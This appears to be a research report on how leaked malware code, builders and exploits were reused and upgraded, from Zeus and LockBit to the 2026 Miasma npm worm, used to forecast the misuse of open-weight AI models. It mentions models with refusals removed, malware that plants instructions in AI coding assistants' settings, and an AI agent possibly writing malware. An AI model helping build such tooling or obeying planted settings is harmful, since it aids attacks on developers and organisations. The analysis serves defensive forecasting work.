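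Buyers also had to worry about fraud. In 2013 a seller advertised what he called a new version of DNSChanger, an older piece of malware. Forum members said it strongly resembled a project that its author had abandoned the year before (Krebs on Security, 2013). Forums tried to reduce the risk with reputation points and an escrow service, which held the buyer's money until both sides had checked the goods. A seller with a good record could therefore charge more because buyers trusted him.

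Sellers of criminal AI services such as WormGPT are in a similar position, because their customers could download an open-weight model for free. If these sellers resemble those of Citadel, they can stay in business without having a better model than everyone else, as long as they save their customers some work.

### ZeusVM and LockBit leaked as builders

A leaked builder gives people the part of a kit that a paying customer would have used. An early example was SpyEye, whose builder a French security researcher known as Xylitol cracked in the second quarter of 2011. The cracked version no longer contained the name that tied each copy to its original buyer. By the third quarter, the security company Damballa had identified 11 new criminal operators who were using it, as reported in Bodmer, in *SpyEye being kicked to the curb by its customers?*

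Xylitol also spotted the ZeusVM leak four years later. MalwareMustDie, a group of volunteer researchers, learned of it on 26 June 2015 and disclosed it in July, warning people to expect more botnets. The package contained the builder and the control panel's source code, but not the builder's source code, so people who downloaded it could not easily change the malware the builder produced. Security Affairs' *KINS Malware Builder Leaked on numerous crime forums* corrected early reports that the builder's source code had leaked too.

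Despite its name, the leaked KINS Builder produced ZeusVM, which hid its settings inside an ordinary picture file. Help Net Security's *Another malware building toolkit leaked, botnets already popping up* reported that new botnets were already appearing when the news came out. The sellers had meanwhile moved on to version 3 and were asking $5,000 for it, according to The Register's *BOT-GEDDON coming after ZeusVM leak, hacker warns*.

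LockBit's builder is better documented. LockBit is a ransomware gang that lets other criminals, called affiliates, use its software for a share of the ransoms. It introduced version 3.0 in June 2022, and the builder for that version leaked on 21 September. Paganini attributed the leak to a developer who had fallen out with the gang (*A disgruntled developer is the alleged source of the leak*, 2022).

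A group called Bl00dy was the first known to use the builder in an attack, against a Ukrainian organisation. Paganini (2022) reported this in *Bl00dy ransomware gang started using leaked LockBit 3.0 builder in attacks* on 28 September, a week after the leak. Bl00dy had previously used leaked tools from two other ransomware gangs, Babuk and Conti, according to Security Affairs.

Kaspersky's incident responders also dealt with an attack immediately after the leak. The attackers called themselves the National Hazard Agency, a name nobody had heard before. They wrote their own ransom note, which stated the price and gave an email address, whereas LockBit made its victims negotiate on its website.

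Kaspersky's 2023 Securelist article *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* analyzed 396 different LockBit 3.0 samples. The dates inside the files indicated that most came from the leaked builder, though some dated from June and July 2022, before the leak. Many of the settings were the builder's defaults, and only some contained minor changes. Kaspersky's analysts took this as a sign that the attackers were in a hurry or lazy. 90% of the samples had the same option for spreading across a victim's network switched on.

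Outsiders made at least some of these samples. In 77 of them (19%), the ransom note did not include the name LockBit, which the real gang would be unlikely to leave out. Outsiders probably made more than 19%, because some may have kept the name to frighten victims.

LockBit survived the leak of its builder. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most prolific ransomware franchise of 2024. Affiliates could have used the free builder and kept the whole ransom, but many evidently still accepted the gang's offer of up to 80%. In exchange for the gang's share, they got a negotiation website, a searchable site for publishing stolen data and a name that victims recognised. This resembles the Citadel case, except that LockBit took a share of the proceeds instead of a monthly fee.

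The LockBit builder also stayed in use. Kaspersky described attackers still making customised ransomware with it long after the leak. In *XWorm's Shape-Shifting Arsenal*, Contreras describes a campaign, found by Splunk's researchers, in which attackers broke in with two remote-control programs and then installed ransomware made with the builder. One of the programs was XWorm, which had leaks of its own.

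### XWorm leaked, and new sellers took over

XWorm gives its operator remote control of a victim's computer. It has a small core program and a set of plugins that each do one job, such as stealing passwords or switching on the webcam. It appeared in 2022, and its developer, XCoder, posted regular updates on Telegram until the second half of 2024. Then he deleted his account without explanation, and version 5.6 appeared to be the last.

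Cracked copies of version 5.6 soon spread, and some contained malware aimed at the people who downloaded them. One such builder infected over 18,459 devices worldwide, according to The Hacker News (2025). Because free copies carried this risk, a reputable seller could charge for a safe one.

On 4 June 2025, an account called XCoderTools announced XWorm version 6.0 on a hacking forum. Nobody could tell whether this was the original developer or someone exploiting the name. Trellix's *XWorm V6* found that the program it installed on victims' computers had the same functions as version 5.6 and communicated in the same way. A cracked version of the builder came out that month, and the source code of a modified version 6.4 followed in August.

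Alcantara (2026), writing for the security company Netskope in *XWorm Reborn*, tracked the consequences. Since its report of July 2025, Netskope had identified four more versions in circulation (6.4, 6.5, 7.2 and 7.4), and the number of plugins had risen from 35 to 46. XWorm's operators could now get a victim's location and listen through the microphone.

Some of the plugins had existed before and were only missing from version 6.0, while others relied on code that was already public. Trellix found that XWorm's tools for getting past Chrome's password protection came from a project on GitHub. Version 6.5 also has a plugin named ResetSurvival, and Trellix had earlier seen an XWorm operator use a separate script to survive a factory reset of the victim's computer. If the plugin does what its name suggests, somebody turned one operator's existing technique into a standard feature, which would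 make XWorm's less skilled users more capable.

Netskope's detections more than quadrupled between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. In the first half of 2026 they ran at seven times the third-quarter level, then fell to 1,236 in the third quarter of 2026, still four times as many as a year earlier. The leak probably contributed to the increase, but its effect can't be separated from that of the relaunch in these figures. Version 6.0 had just gone on sale, and Trellix saw its use rise quickly. Alcantara attributes the initial surge to the leak and describes the third quarter of 2025 as a pre-leak baseline, but that quarter began after the cracked builder came out and included the source code leak.

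Versions 6.5 and 7.4 both check for a valid licence. Whoever now develops them started charging again for a program that had leaked twice within three months.

### Source leaks and builder leaks compared

| | Source code leaks | Builder leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | First kit based on Zeus reported after three and a half months, Citadel after seven | First known attack with LockBit's builder after about a week, new ZeusVM botnets within weeks |
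| Skill needed | A programmer to change the code, and more work to maintain a kit | Filling in a form, then reaching victims and collecting the money |
| Novelty of the result | Almost none in Ice IX, about a third of the program in Citadel | New names, ransom notes and contact addresses |

The difference in speed is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because the Zeus figures are lags to a new product, while the LockBit figure is a lag to an attack. Kruse compiled Zeus as soon as he found it, and a criminal could have done the same and begun stealing that day. Researchers would have had trouble noticing, since the criminal's copy would have looked like any paying customer's. Ransomware victims, by contrast, receive a note that often names the group responsible.

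The difference in novelty is more certain, because a builder limits its user to the options on the form. XWorm seems to be an exception, but its source code leaked two months after the cracked builder, and somebody had to program its new plugins. A builder also gives defenders less to study than source code such as Conti's, as Ahdut of the security company Cynet points out. Because LockBit's developers had not protected their builder against analysis, Kaspersky could still work out how the ransomware stored its settings and then extract those settings from hundreds of samples.

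An open-weight model resembles both a leaked builder and leaked source code in some ways. People who cannot program can use it immediately, as they could a builder, especially if someone else has already removed its refusals. More skilled people can also develop something new from it, as they could from source code. The malware cases suggest that harmful use of unmodified or lightly modified models will begin within days or weeks of a release, and that maintained criminal products will appear some months later. They also suggest that many of those products will be closer to Ice IX than to Citadel.

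## Capability upgrades after malware and exploit leaks

Most derivatives of Mirai, Zeus and LockBit could do little that the originals could not. The exceptions matter more to a forecast of harm, and they have arisen in two ways. Sometimes a skilled group adds new functions to leaked code, such as the exploits added to Mirai. At other times the leak gives its new users a capability they could not have developed, such as an exploit for a flaw that only a government knew about. Programming a new function can take months, but a working exploit can be used the day it leaks.

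### Carberp and the robbery of banks

Carberp was a program for stealing from online bank accounts. In June 2013 a seller offered its source code for $50,000, and before the end of the month anyone could download it. Dark Reading's *Carberp Source Code Leak Likely To Spawn Malware Variants, Innovation* reported the first reactions. Etay Maor of Trusteer ranked Carberp among the most capable banking malware, alongside Zeus and Citadel. Its code included a bootkit, a component that makes malware harder to detect and remove. Sean Bodmer of CounterTack found a large amount of code from Russian banking software in the package and thought someone had probably stolen it from the software's maker. Ken Pickering of CORE Security expected clones, as had followed earlier leaks, and thought criminals in general would become more sophisticated because they had another successful program to study.

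The most damaging derivative was Carbanak, whose operators stole from banks rather than from their customers. Its early versions contained Carberp code, and Kaspersky, which exposed it in February 2015, named it after Carberp and a settings file called anak.cfg. The operators emailed infected attachments to bank employees, then recorded the screens of staff who handled payments to learn their procedures. After two to four months inside a bank's network, they transferred money to their own accounts or made cash machines dispense it to waiting accomplices. Kaspersky estimated that they stole up to $1 billion from up to 100 financial institutions.

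Kaspersky dated the first samples to August 2013, about two months after the leak, and the first infections to December. Two months is quick for programmers starting with unfamiliar code, so the group may have bought the code earlier or known people who had worked on it.

The leak's contribution is also hard to judge. Carberp could already show its operator a victim's screen, and later versions of Carbanak appeared to contain no Carberp code. Much of what the group added was patience and knowledge of how banks move money. The leak probably saved skilled robbers some months of work, and they might well have succeeded without it.

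### Android banking programs

Unlike with Mirai and Zeus, no single leak became the base for most later Android malware, according to Intel 471. Developers built new programs on the leaked code of older ones, then the new programs leaked too, and other people recombined parts of them.

One well-known series of these programs steals banking passwords by placing fake login screens over real banking apps:

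| Program | Appeared | Built from | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankBot | December 2016, when its code appeared on a hacking forum | | |
| Anubis | 2017 | BankBot | Recording keystrokes, encrypting files for ransom |
| Cerberus | June 2019 | New code | |
| ERMAC | August 2021 | Cerberus | A few commands |
| Hook | January 2023 | ERMAC | Live remote control of the phone |

Cerberus is an exception to the pattern. Its developers boasted that they had not reused code from Anubis, and ThreatFabric, a Dutch company that studies mobile malware, agreed after comparing the two. The developers rented Cerberus out for about a year before the team broke up. An auction of the code found no buyer, and the code became free in September 2020.

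ERMAC appeared eleven months after the Cerberus leak and consisted almost entirely of Cerberus code. The same developer then produced Hook, which let a criminal control the victim's phone remotely and transfer money from a device the bank recognized. He said he had written Hook from scratch, but ThreatFabric found that most of it was ERMAC. The important upgrade, remote control, therefore arrived 28 months after the leak and came from a developer who was already renting out malware.

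Alien, another derivative of Cerberus, was offered for rent in early 2020, months before the leak. Its developer must have had a private copy of the Cerberus source code, and Ice IX's author may have had one of Zeus.

### Babuk and the virtual-machine servers

Babuk was a ransomware gang that researchers first described in January 2021. That September, one of its operators leaked the source code of its ransomware, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. The ransomware had separate versions for Windows, network storage devices and VMware's ESXi, which lets one physical server run many virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. Companies keep many of their systems on such servers, so a criminal who encrypts the files on one server can stop dozens of systems at once.

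Defenders got something out of the leak first. Within about two months, researchers used the code to release a free decryption tool.

In March 2022, six months after the leak, Intel 471 looked for new malware and found little that it could directly attribute to Babuk's code. People were reposting the code on criminal forums, but it was unclear whether anyone had built new ransomware from it. A program called Babuk 2.0 had surfaced soon after the leak, and Intel 471 could not tell whether it had the same code.

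Fourteen months later, SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified ten ransomware families with ESXi programs based on Babuk. They had emerged between mid-2022 and spring 2023. SentinelOne's researchers compiled the leaked code to get a clean reference copy, then compared suspected derivatives with it function by function.

Many of the changes were small. The first known Linux version of the Play ransomware searched for files the same way as Babuk and used the same cipher. The Ransom House group's Mario had the same encryption functions, and its most distinctive feature was a long ransom note with very explicit instructions. A third program, XVGV, encrypted some additional file types.

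The groups that used Babuk's leaked code gained a new ability, but this was not a capability upgrade in the strict sense, because Babuk could already encrypt ESXi servers. Ransom House had at first claimed only to steal data, and Play had no known Linux program before. SentinelOne concluded that the leak let criminals attack Linux systems when they might otherwise have lacked the expertise to write a working program.

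Even Conti, a large gang with managers and a human resources department, may have used the leaked Babuk code to get its ESXi ransomware working. Conti's leaked chats from early 2021 show that it had trouble building its own. A working version appeared in April 2022, and what looks like an earlier test version closely resembles Babuk. SentinelOne also considered another explanation for the resemblance, that Conti, Babuk and a third gang, REvil, had all hired the same developer. REvil's ESXi ransomware was in use three months before the leak, although its connection to Babuk is tentative.

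#### Why the derivatives took so long to appear

Part of the delay was in detection. SentinelOne points out that researchers concentrate on Windows, so they can miss a developing trend in Linux malware. Conti's working program and Cheerscrypt both appeared within weeks of Intel 471's article. Trend Micro detected Cheerscrypt in several attacks on ESXi servers in the spring of 2022 and traced it to Babuk's code. The people behind both programs were probably already at work when Intel 471 found so little.

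Skill explains some of the rest. Ransomware gangs had long experience with Windows, so Babuk's Windows version offered them little they could not already get. The ESXi version was more valuable because fewer criminals had the skill to write one, but that also meant fewer could adapt, test and fix it.

More attackers also had to want ransomware for ESXi servers. Alex Delamotte, a SentinelOne researcher, told SC Media that the ESXiArgs campaign probably drove the increase in Babuk derivatives in the first half of 2023 by showing a wider audience how much damage such ransomware could do. ESXiArgs struck in February 2023, so it cannot explain the families that emerged in 2022. SentinelOne found little similarity between ESXiArgs and Babuk beyond a cipher that anyone can use, although some reports called ESXiArgs a Babuk derivative.

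The ESXi programs of LockBit, Black Basta, Hive and ALPHV, four of the leading gangs, had no obvious similarity to Babuk either. These gangs could evidently write or buy their own. The leak seems to have mattered most to slightly less capable groups, which had access to victims and fell into Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

### The Shadow Brokers, WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 14 April 2017 it released a set of tools for attacking Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, was an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. An attacker could use it to run programs on another computer without a password and without its owner clicking on anything. The exploits were compiled programs that came with a menu-driven tool for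 launching them, so the release was more like a leaked builder than a source code leak.

Microsoft had published a patch on 14 March, a month before the release. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. The patch protected against EternalBlue, but many organisations had not installed it.

By early May, criminals were using EternalBlue to spread Adylkuzz, a program that makes other people's computers generate cryptocurrency for its operator. Few people noticed, because Adylkuzz ran quietly. Then, on 12 May, 28 days after the release, the ransomware WannaCry began to spread, infecting more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

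WannaCry provides a nearly controlled comparison of the same malware with and without a leaked exploit. Symantec found that attackers had used a version almost identical to the May 2017 one in a few targeted attacks from February to April. The earlier version spread inside a network with stolen passwords and infected over 100 computers in one organisation within two minutes, but it did not spread between organisations by itself. The main change in the May version was the addition of the leaked exploit EternalBlue, which turned minor ransomware into a worldwide outbreak.

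WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ran from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms. The outbreak slowed on the first day because Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered a web address that WannaCry checked before encrypting anything. The program stopped if the address responded. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

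Few of the infected computers were too old to get the patch. Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected machines it could see ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the release. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. Once inside a company, it spread using two NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from infected computers. The passwords also let it reach patched computers, so one unpatched machine could endanger a whole network. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

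The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, a figure a former official confirmed to Wired. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. The leak was not responsible for the whole $10 billion, because the malicious software update and the stolen passwords would have done serious damage without the NSA's exploits.

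Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some of these tools from March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 release. The group may have copied them from an NSA attack on its own network. The leak therefore helped governments with strong hacking units less than it helped people such as Adylkuzz's operators, who had no prospect of finding a flaw like this one themselves.

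### Hacking Team: a lag of two days and a lag of years

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spying software to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including emails, source code and exploits for flaws unknown to the makers of the affected software. In its notes, Hacking Team described one of these flaws, in Adobe Flash, as "the most beautiful Flash bug for the last four years". Most web browsers then used Flash to play videos and games.

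By 7 July criminals had added the Flash exploit to several exploit kits, which are off-the-shelf tools that sit on a web page and try to infect visitors' computers. Adobe released a patch on 8 July, so for about a day criminals had a working exploit that even careful users could not patch against. A week later Adobe fixed two more Flash flaws from the same leak. The kits' operators could move so fast because they already had web pages, visitors and malware to install, and needed to replace only one component.

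Other parts of the leak took much longer to appear in attacks. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, described a group called Callisto that used Hacking Team's spying software in targeted emails from early 2016. Callisto set up the software from the leaked installation files, much as a paying customer would have, without using the source code.

In 2020 Kaspersky reported attacks on diplomats and aid organisations with an implant that hid in a computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up, and so survived even if the owner replaced the hard disk. Its makers had adapted it from Hacking Team's leaked source code. Kaspersky dated the attackers' activity to 2017–2019, so probably at least two years passed before anyone used this part of the leak. The capability was in the public files from the first day, but using it required someone to understand firmware well enough to adapt the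 code and then get it onto a particular diplomat's computer. Few criminals had any reason to take that trouble.

### Miasma: a published worm and its successors

The most recent case, Miasma, involves two publications within a month. It spreads through npm, a public library from which JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. Its ancestor, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025 and was the first self-replicating worm on npm, according to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud*. Shai-Hulud stole credentials from the computers of programmers who installed an infected package, then used the credentials to publish infected versions of the packages those programmers maintained.

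A criminal group called TeamPCP ran a later version, Mini Shai-Hulud, and published the worm's source code on GitHub on 12 May 2026. Intel 471's *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) dates the publication a day later and reports that the group also announced a contest with a prize of about $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest compromise.

Copycats appeared within days. Enterprise Security Tech's *Open Source Worm Code Sparks New Wave of npm Supply Chain Attacks* describes their packages as low-effort variations, some with names slightly different from those of popular packages.

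The first big wave came on 1 June, 20 days after publication. Attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to put a worm, which the security company Wiz named Miasma, into 32 of Red Hat's software packages. Two days later, a variant infected 57 more packages in under two hours. Its developers had moved the instruction that starts the worm into a file that many security tools did not inspect. On 5 June the campaign reached Microsoft, and GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, according to Dataminr (2026).

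#### Whether Miasma was a copycat's work

OX Security attributed Miasma to TeamPCP copycats using modified Shai-Hulud code. But *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that Wiz, Microsoft and Unit 42 all traced the code to Mini Shai-Hulud and said they could not rule out a copycat, so TeamPCP itself may have been responsible. Dataminr thinks a separate group is more likely, because of technical differences and because whoever later published Miasma's code named TeamPCP as an inspiration.

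If a copycat wrote Miasma, it is one of the fastest upgrades of leaked malware on record. The worm encrypted itself differently for each infection, so antivirus programs could not recognise it from the fingerprint of an earlier copy. It also had new functions for stealing Google and Microsoft cloud credentials.

A week after the Red Hat attack, Miasma's own source code became public. Dataminr and Intel 471 date the release to 9 June. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes copies appearing in many GitHub repositories, most of which probably belonged to programmers whose accounts the attackers had taken over. The code could do more than the malware it was descended from. It could hide instructions in the settings of 15 AI coding assistants, so that the worm would start again when a programmer opened an infected project, and it had functions for spreading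 through the equivalent libraries for Python and Ruby.

The developers' own documentation listed the Google and Microsoft cloud functions as broken and several ways of spreading as untested. Of the 15 coding assistants in the code, Dataminr found only three in the files recovered from the 5 June attack. A list of functions in published malware is therefore a poor guide to what the malware can do.

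SafeDep took some of the documentation as a sign that an AI coding agent had written and maintained the program. Documentation style is weak evidence of that, but the use of an agent would help explain how the program gained so many functions, some of them untested, so quickly.

#### Attacks since the release of Miasma's code

Researchers have reported several related attacks since 9 June, and it is hard to connect any of them firmly to the published Miasma code:

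| Date (2026) | What happened | Evidence about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Infected versions of 23 npm packages | New encryption keys, probably a new group |
| 14 July | Infected packages from the AsyncAPI project | Malware named after Miasma |
| 4 August | ChainDrop, a worm that reached over 400 packages | Zscaler links it to TeamPCP |
| 28 August | Ten infected versions of one package | Attributed to Mini Shai-Hulud |
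| September | Four infected releases | A Shai-Hulud payload that researchers already knew |

The June attack is the best candidate. OX Security's *Alright Lets See If This Works* (2026) inferred from the encryption keys that a new group was behind it. But the malware also traces back to an earlier variant, Hades, which Zscaler dates to 7 June. If the same people made both, they had the code before it was public.

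The July attack potentially had the widest reach, since the AsyncAPI packages together had about 2.9 million downloads a week. SafeDep calls the malware Miasma RAT, but a shared name doesn't prove that its makers started from the published code.

ChainDrop spread to more packages than either of the early June Miasma waves. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a far higher total than Zscaler does. If Zscaler attributed the attack correctly, the original group carried out the biggest attack of the summer, so ChainDrop provides little evidence about copycats.

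The last two attacks appear to have used the older worm, from which Miasma was derived. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the August attack to that worm. Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) reports that the payload in the September packages had not been seen for 111 days when the security company Aikido found it again, so whoever used it apparently saw no need for the newer code.

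Forecasters disagreed about what the releases would lead to. In June, Dataminr expected derivative campaigns to accelerate in the second half of the year. At the end of July, Intel 471 expected no large surge in copycat attacks, because an attacker still has to know how programmers publish packages, where they leave credentials exposed and which victims to choose. Events up to September fit Intel 471's forecast somewhat better. Attacks continued, but most of the serious ones look like the work of capable groups, some of which probably already had the code.

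### What made an upgrade fast or slow

| Release | Later event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit, July 2015 | Exploit kits include it | 2 days |
| Shai-Hulud code, May 2026 | Miasma infects Red Hat's packages | 20 days |
| EternalBlue, April 2017 | WannaCry | 28 days |
| Carberp code, June 2013 | First Carbanak infections | About 6 months |
| Babuk code, September 2021 | Conti's ESXi ransomware, then Cheerscrypt | 7 to 8 months |
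| Cerberus code, September 2020 | Hook | 28 months |

Upgrades came quickly when the release contained a working version of the difficult part and the people who picked it up already had everything else. WannaCry's developers had ransomware that lacked only a way to spread between organisations. Exploit kit operators had an established business and could easily add a new exploit to their kits. Whoever made Miasma started with a complete, proven worm and could test changes on npm and see within hours whether they worked.

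Carbanak's operators had to spend months learning how each bank worked, which they could not have learned from any leak. Hook's developer had to write a remote-control function that Cerberus's code did not provide. Babuk's code contained the difficult part but still spread slowly, because few criminals both wanted to attack ESXi servers and knew enough about Linux to adapt the program. Hacking Team's firmware implant was public for even longer before someone had a use for it, which shows that a leaked capability can go unused for years.

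A patch had little effect on how soon attackers used an exploit. They used EternalBlue a month after it leaked, even though a fix was available before the leak. Patching did affect how many victims they could reach and for how long. Estimates of damage therefore depend at least as much on how defenders patch as on how fast attackers act.

These cases suggest that some open-weight models would improve criminals' capabilities sooner than others. A model that can write working exploits, as GLM-5.3 can, gives many of its users an ability they lacked, and criminals who already have access to victims could use it within days or weeks. A model that mainly helps programmers work faster would probably improve criminals' capabilities more slowly, since in the malware cases building something new on leaked code usually took at least half a year.

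## Who modified leaked malware, and how long it took

The lags vary widely across the leaks described so far. Each lag in the table is the time from when the code or tool became free to download to the first event of its kind that researchers reported. "Unknown" means a date is missing, and "None known" means researchers have described derivatives but no capability upgrade.

| Leak | Date | First derivative | First kit | First capability upgrade | Who was responsible |
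|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gozi source code | 2010 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (ISFB) | Unidentified criminals |
| Zeus source code | May 2011 | 3½ months (Ice IX) | 3½ months (Ice IX) | 7 months or more (Citadel) | Vendors |
| Carberp source code | June 2013 | 2 months (Carbanak) | Within 4 months (a component of KINS) | 6 months (Carbanak) | Bank robbers, a vendor |
| ZeusVM builder | June 2015 | Weeks | Unknown | None known | Copyists |
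| Hacking Team files | July 2015 | 2 days | 2 days (exploit kits) | 2 days (exploit kits) | Exploit kit operators |
| ISFB source code | Probably 2015 | By April 2016 (GozNym) | Unknown | By April 2016 (GozNym) | An established criminal group |
| Mirai source code | September 2016 | Days | Unknown | 8 weeks (router exploit) | Botnet operators |
| EternalBlue exploit | April 2017 | About 3 weeks (Adylkuzz) | Unknown | 28 days (WannaCry) | Criminals, then a group linked to North Korea |
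| Cerberus source code | September 2020 | 11 months (ERMAC) | 11 months (ERMAC) | 28 months (Hook) | One vendor |
| Babuk source code | September 2021 | Under 3 months (Rook) | Unknown | None in the strict sense | Ransomware gangs |
| Chaos builder | April 2022 | 1 month (Yashma) | Unknown | None known | Copyists |
| LockBit builder | September 2022 | 1 week (Bl00dy) | Unknown | None known | Copyists and small gangs |
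| XWorm source code | August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (new plugins by 2026) | Vendors |
| Shai-Hulud source code | May 2026 | Days | Unknown | 20 days (Miasma) | Copycats, perhaps also the original group |

For twelve of these leaks, there is a usable figure for how long the first derivative took to appear, and in seven of them it took about a month or less. Babuk's first derivative was Rook, ransomware that appeared in late November 2021 and that SentinelOne described the next month. Capability upgrades took from two days to 28 months. Four arrived within two months. Three of those depended on an exploit, and the fourth, Miasma, may have been the original group's own work.

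Averaging these lags would make upgrades look faster than they are, because the average leaves out leaks that never led to an upgrade. Some of the people involved also had a head start, such as Ice IX's author, who probably had the Zeus code before the public did. The lags depend on what counts as an upgrade. The Ramnit worm had absorbed some Zeus code by August 2011, and counting it as an upgrade of Zeus would halve the lag for Zeus.

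### What different people changed

Low-skill copyists mostly change names, passwords, ransom notes and contact addresses. The builder for the Chaos ransomware leaked in April 2022, and a renamed version called Yashma appeared the next month. Cisco Talos saw several new strains made with Yashma in 2023. One group demanded its ransom in Kuwaiti dinars, and another seems to have imitated WannaCry's ransom note. Many of the newcomers using leaked code or builders demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, whereas well-known gangs typically asked for millions. Talos suggests these newcomers were beginners or working alone. But one newcomer, RA Group, which used leaked Babuk code, began operating in April 2023 and soon compromised three organisations in the United States and one in South Korea, Talos reported.

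Vendors make the changes their customers will pay for. Citadel's developers let buyers vote on new functions, and Hook's developer added remote control to a product he already rented out.

Established criminal groups tend to combine part of a leak with malware they already run. Nymaim was a program that installed other malware on a victim's computer. In April 2016, Kessem and Keshet of IBM reported that its operators appeared to have combined it with part of the ISFB code. They used the result, GozNym, against more than 24 American and Canadian banks and stole millions of dollars. Groups like this often don't need a leak. According to a Kaspersky press release carried by Zawya, organised ransomware gangs often have their own programs, while lone criminals frequently rely on leaked ones.

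State groups changed the leaked tools very little. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya put EternalBlue into their own malware, and APT28 used Moobot to install its own programs on routers.

Researchers mostly modify leaked code to study it, as SentinelOne did when it compiled Babuk for comparison. Their changes can also help criminals. The 11 new SpyEye operators whom Bodmer counted were using a builder that a researcher had cracked.

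Nobody has counted how many derivatives each of these groups made. Copyists probably made the most, judging by the thousands of near-identical Mirai samples. But others, including Carbanak's operators, Citadel's customers and the makers of NotPetya, did most of the financial damage. The main exception is the attack on Dyn, which used copied code.

### ISFB: the same code seven years later

Most of the lags in the table cover a leak's first year, but the history of ISFB shows what can happen later. Its predecessor was Gozi, banking malware that Nikita Kuzmin wrote partly with code from older malware, including a spying program called Ursnif. Check Point Research's *Gozi* (2020) recounts how Gozi's source code leaked in 2010 and other people developed ISFB from it. Unlike the original Gozi, ISFB could add fields to a bank's web page, as Zeus did. ISFB's source code later leaked too.

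Researchers disagree about when the source code used in GozNym leaked. Check Point Research found that most evidence pointed to 2015 and some to 2013. Barabosch, writing for Deutsche Telekom, gives 2014, and IBM's security research group, X-Force, gives late 2015. GozNym could therefore have appeared as little as four months or as much as three years after the leak.

VMRay's *The Nightmare of Tracking Open-Source Malware* describes numerous ISFB variants, many of them still in active development five years after the leak. Tamas Boczan, who led the security company's threat analysis team, found that the part of the program that runs on the victim's computer was often almost identical across variants, apart from its settings. VMRay says that when developers did change the leaked code, they did so because their customers asked them to. Banks had begun to check which device an account holder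 was using and to require a second proof of identity, so developers modified the modules that steal from browsers and record keystrokes and screens.

Check Point Research also found that the variants were far more similar than different. Every variant disguised its messages to the control server in the same way, and many users of one version never changed its default encryption key.

A few forks, including Dreambot and RM3, went further. Dreambot could reach its control servers through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. At one point it had 450,000 victims. RM3 appeared in 2017, and the group behind it put most of its effort into avoiding researchers. Its servers rejected connections from computers outside the countries the group was targeting, and its first-stage servers stayed online only briefly.

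Leaked code still took work to maintain. Nemes, Lebegue and Valdez (2022), researchers at the security company Mandiant, explain in *From RM3 to LDR4* that keeping so many forks up to date is complicated and leads to mistakes. They believe the developers had begun merging the forks into one. RM3 depended on Internet Explorer for some of its communication and stopped being viable in June 2022, when Microsoft finished removing the browser from Windows. The researchers first saw a successor, LDR4, that same month.

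LDR4 had no banking functions but gave its operator remote control of a computer, which is useful for preparing a ransomware attack. In 2020, Barabosch had already described a fork that somebody had turned into a tool for reconnaissance and installing other programs. About seven years after the leak, people were still developing this code, but for a different kind of crime. A forecast that covers only the first year after a release would miss this.

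### How much work a leak can save

*The MalSource Dataset* and *MASCOT* both estimate how much labour goes into malware. *The MalSource Dataset* uses source code collected in 2015 and 2016 from online malware repositories and old virus-writing forums. Its 456 samples came from 428 families, so it rarely includes two versions of the same program.

*MASCOT* collected malware only from GitHub. It searched for malware terms in several languages and used each project's description to confirm that the project was malicious. It then checked the same programmers' other projects and the forks of each one, discarding forks whose owners had changed only a description or some settings.

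The average program has 6,567 lines of code in *The MalSource Dataset* and 5,721 in *MASCOT*. *MASCOT* suggests that malware has become more compact. The difference could equally come from where the samples were collected, because the older *MalSource* collection includes professional kits such as Zeus (61,752 lines), while GitHub has many small amateur projects.

Both studies estimate effort with a formula that the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981, after studying 63 projects at an aerospace company:

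Effort in person-months = a × (lines of code ÷ 1,000)^b

The usual values for small teams are a = 2.4 and b = 1.05. For a program of *MASCOT*'s average size, the formula gives 2.4 × 5.721^1.05, or about 15 person-months. *MASCOT* reports a higher average effort, 17.47 person-months, probably because estimated effort grows faster than program size and a few large programs pull the average up.

By this estimate, a leak of average size saves its user more than a year of work. The estimate for Zeus is about 182 person-months, or 15 person-years. KINS, which its developers built on Zeus, has 89,460 lines of code, and its estimate is 269 person-months. If KINS kept all of the Zeus code, its developers got about two-thirds of that work from the leak.

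These figures are upper bounds on the work saved. The formula treats every line as newly written, but malware authors copy heavily. For example, the Cairuh worm and the Hexbot botnet share a 22,709-line packer, which disguises a program from antivirus software. The formula counts that packer as about 64 person-months of work in each program. Someone without the leaked code could also have copied from other malware, so only part of the saving is due to the leak. And whoever downloads the code still has to understand it, change it and set up servers.

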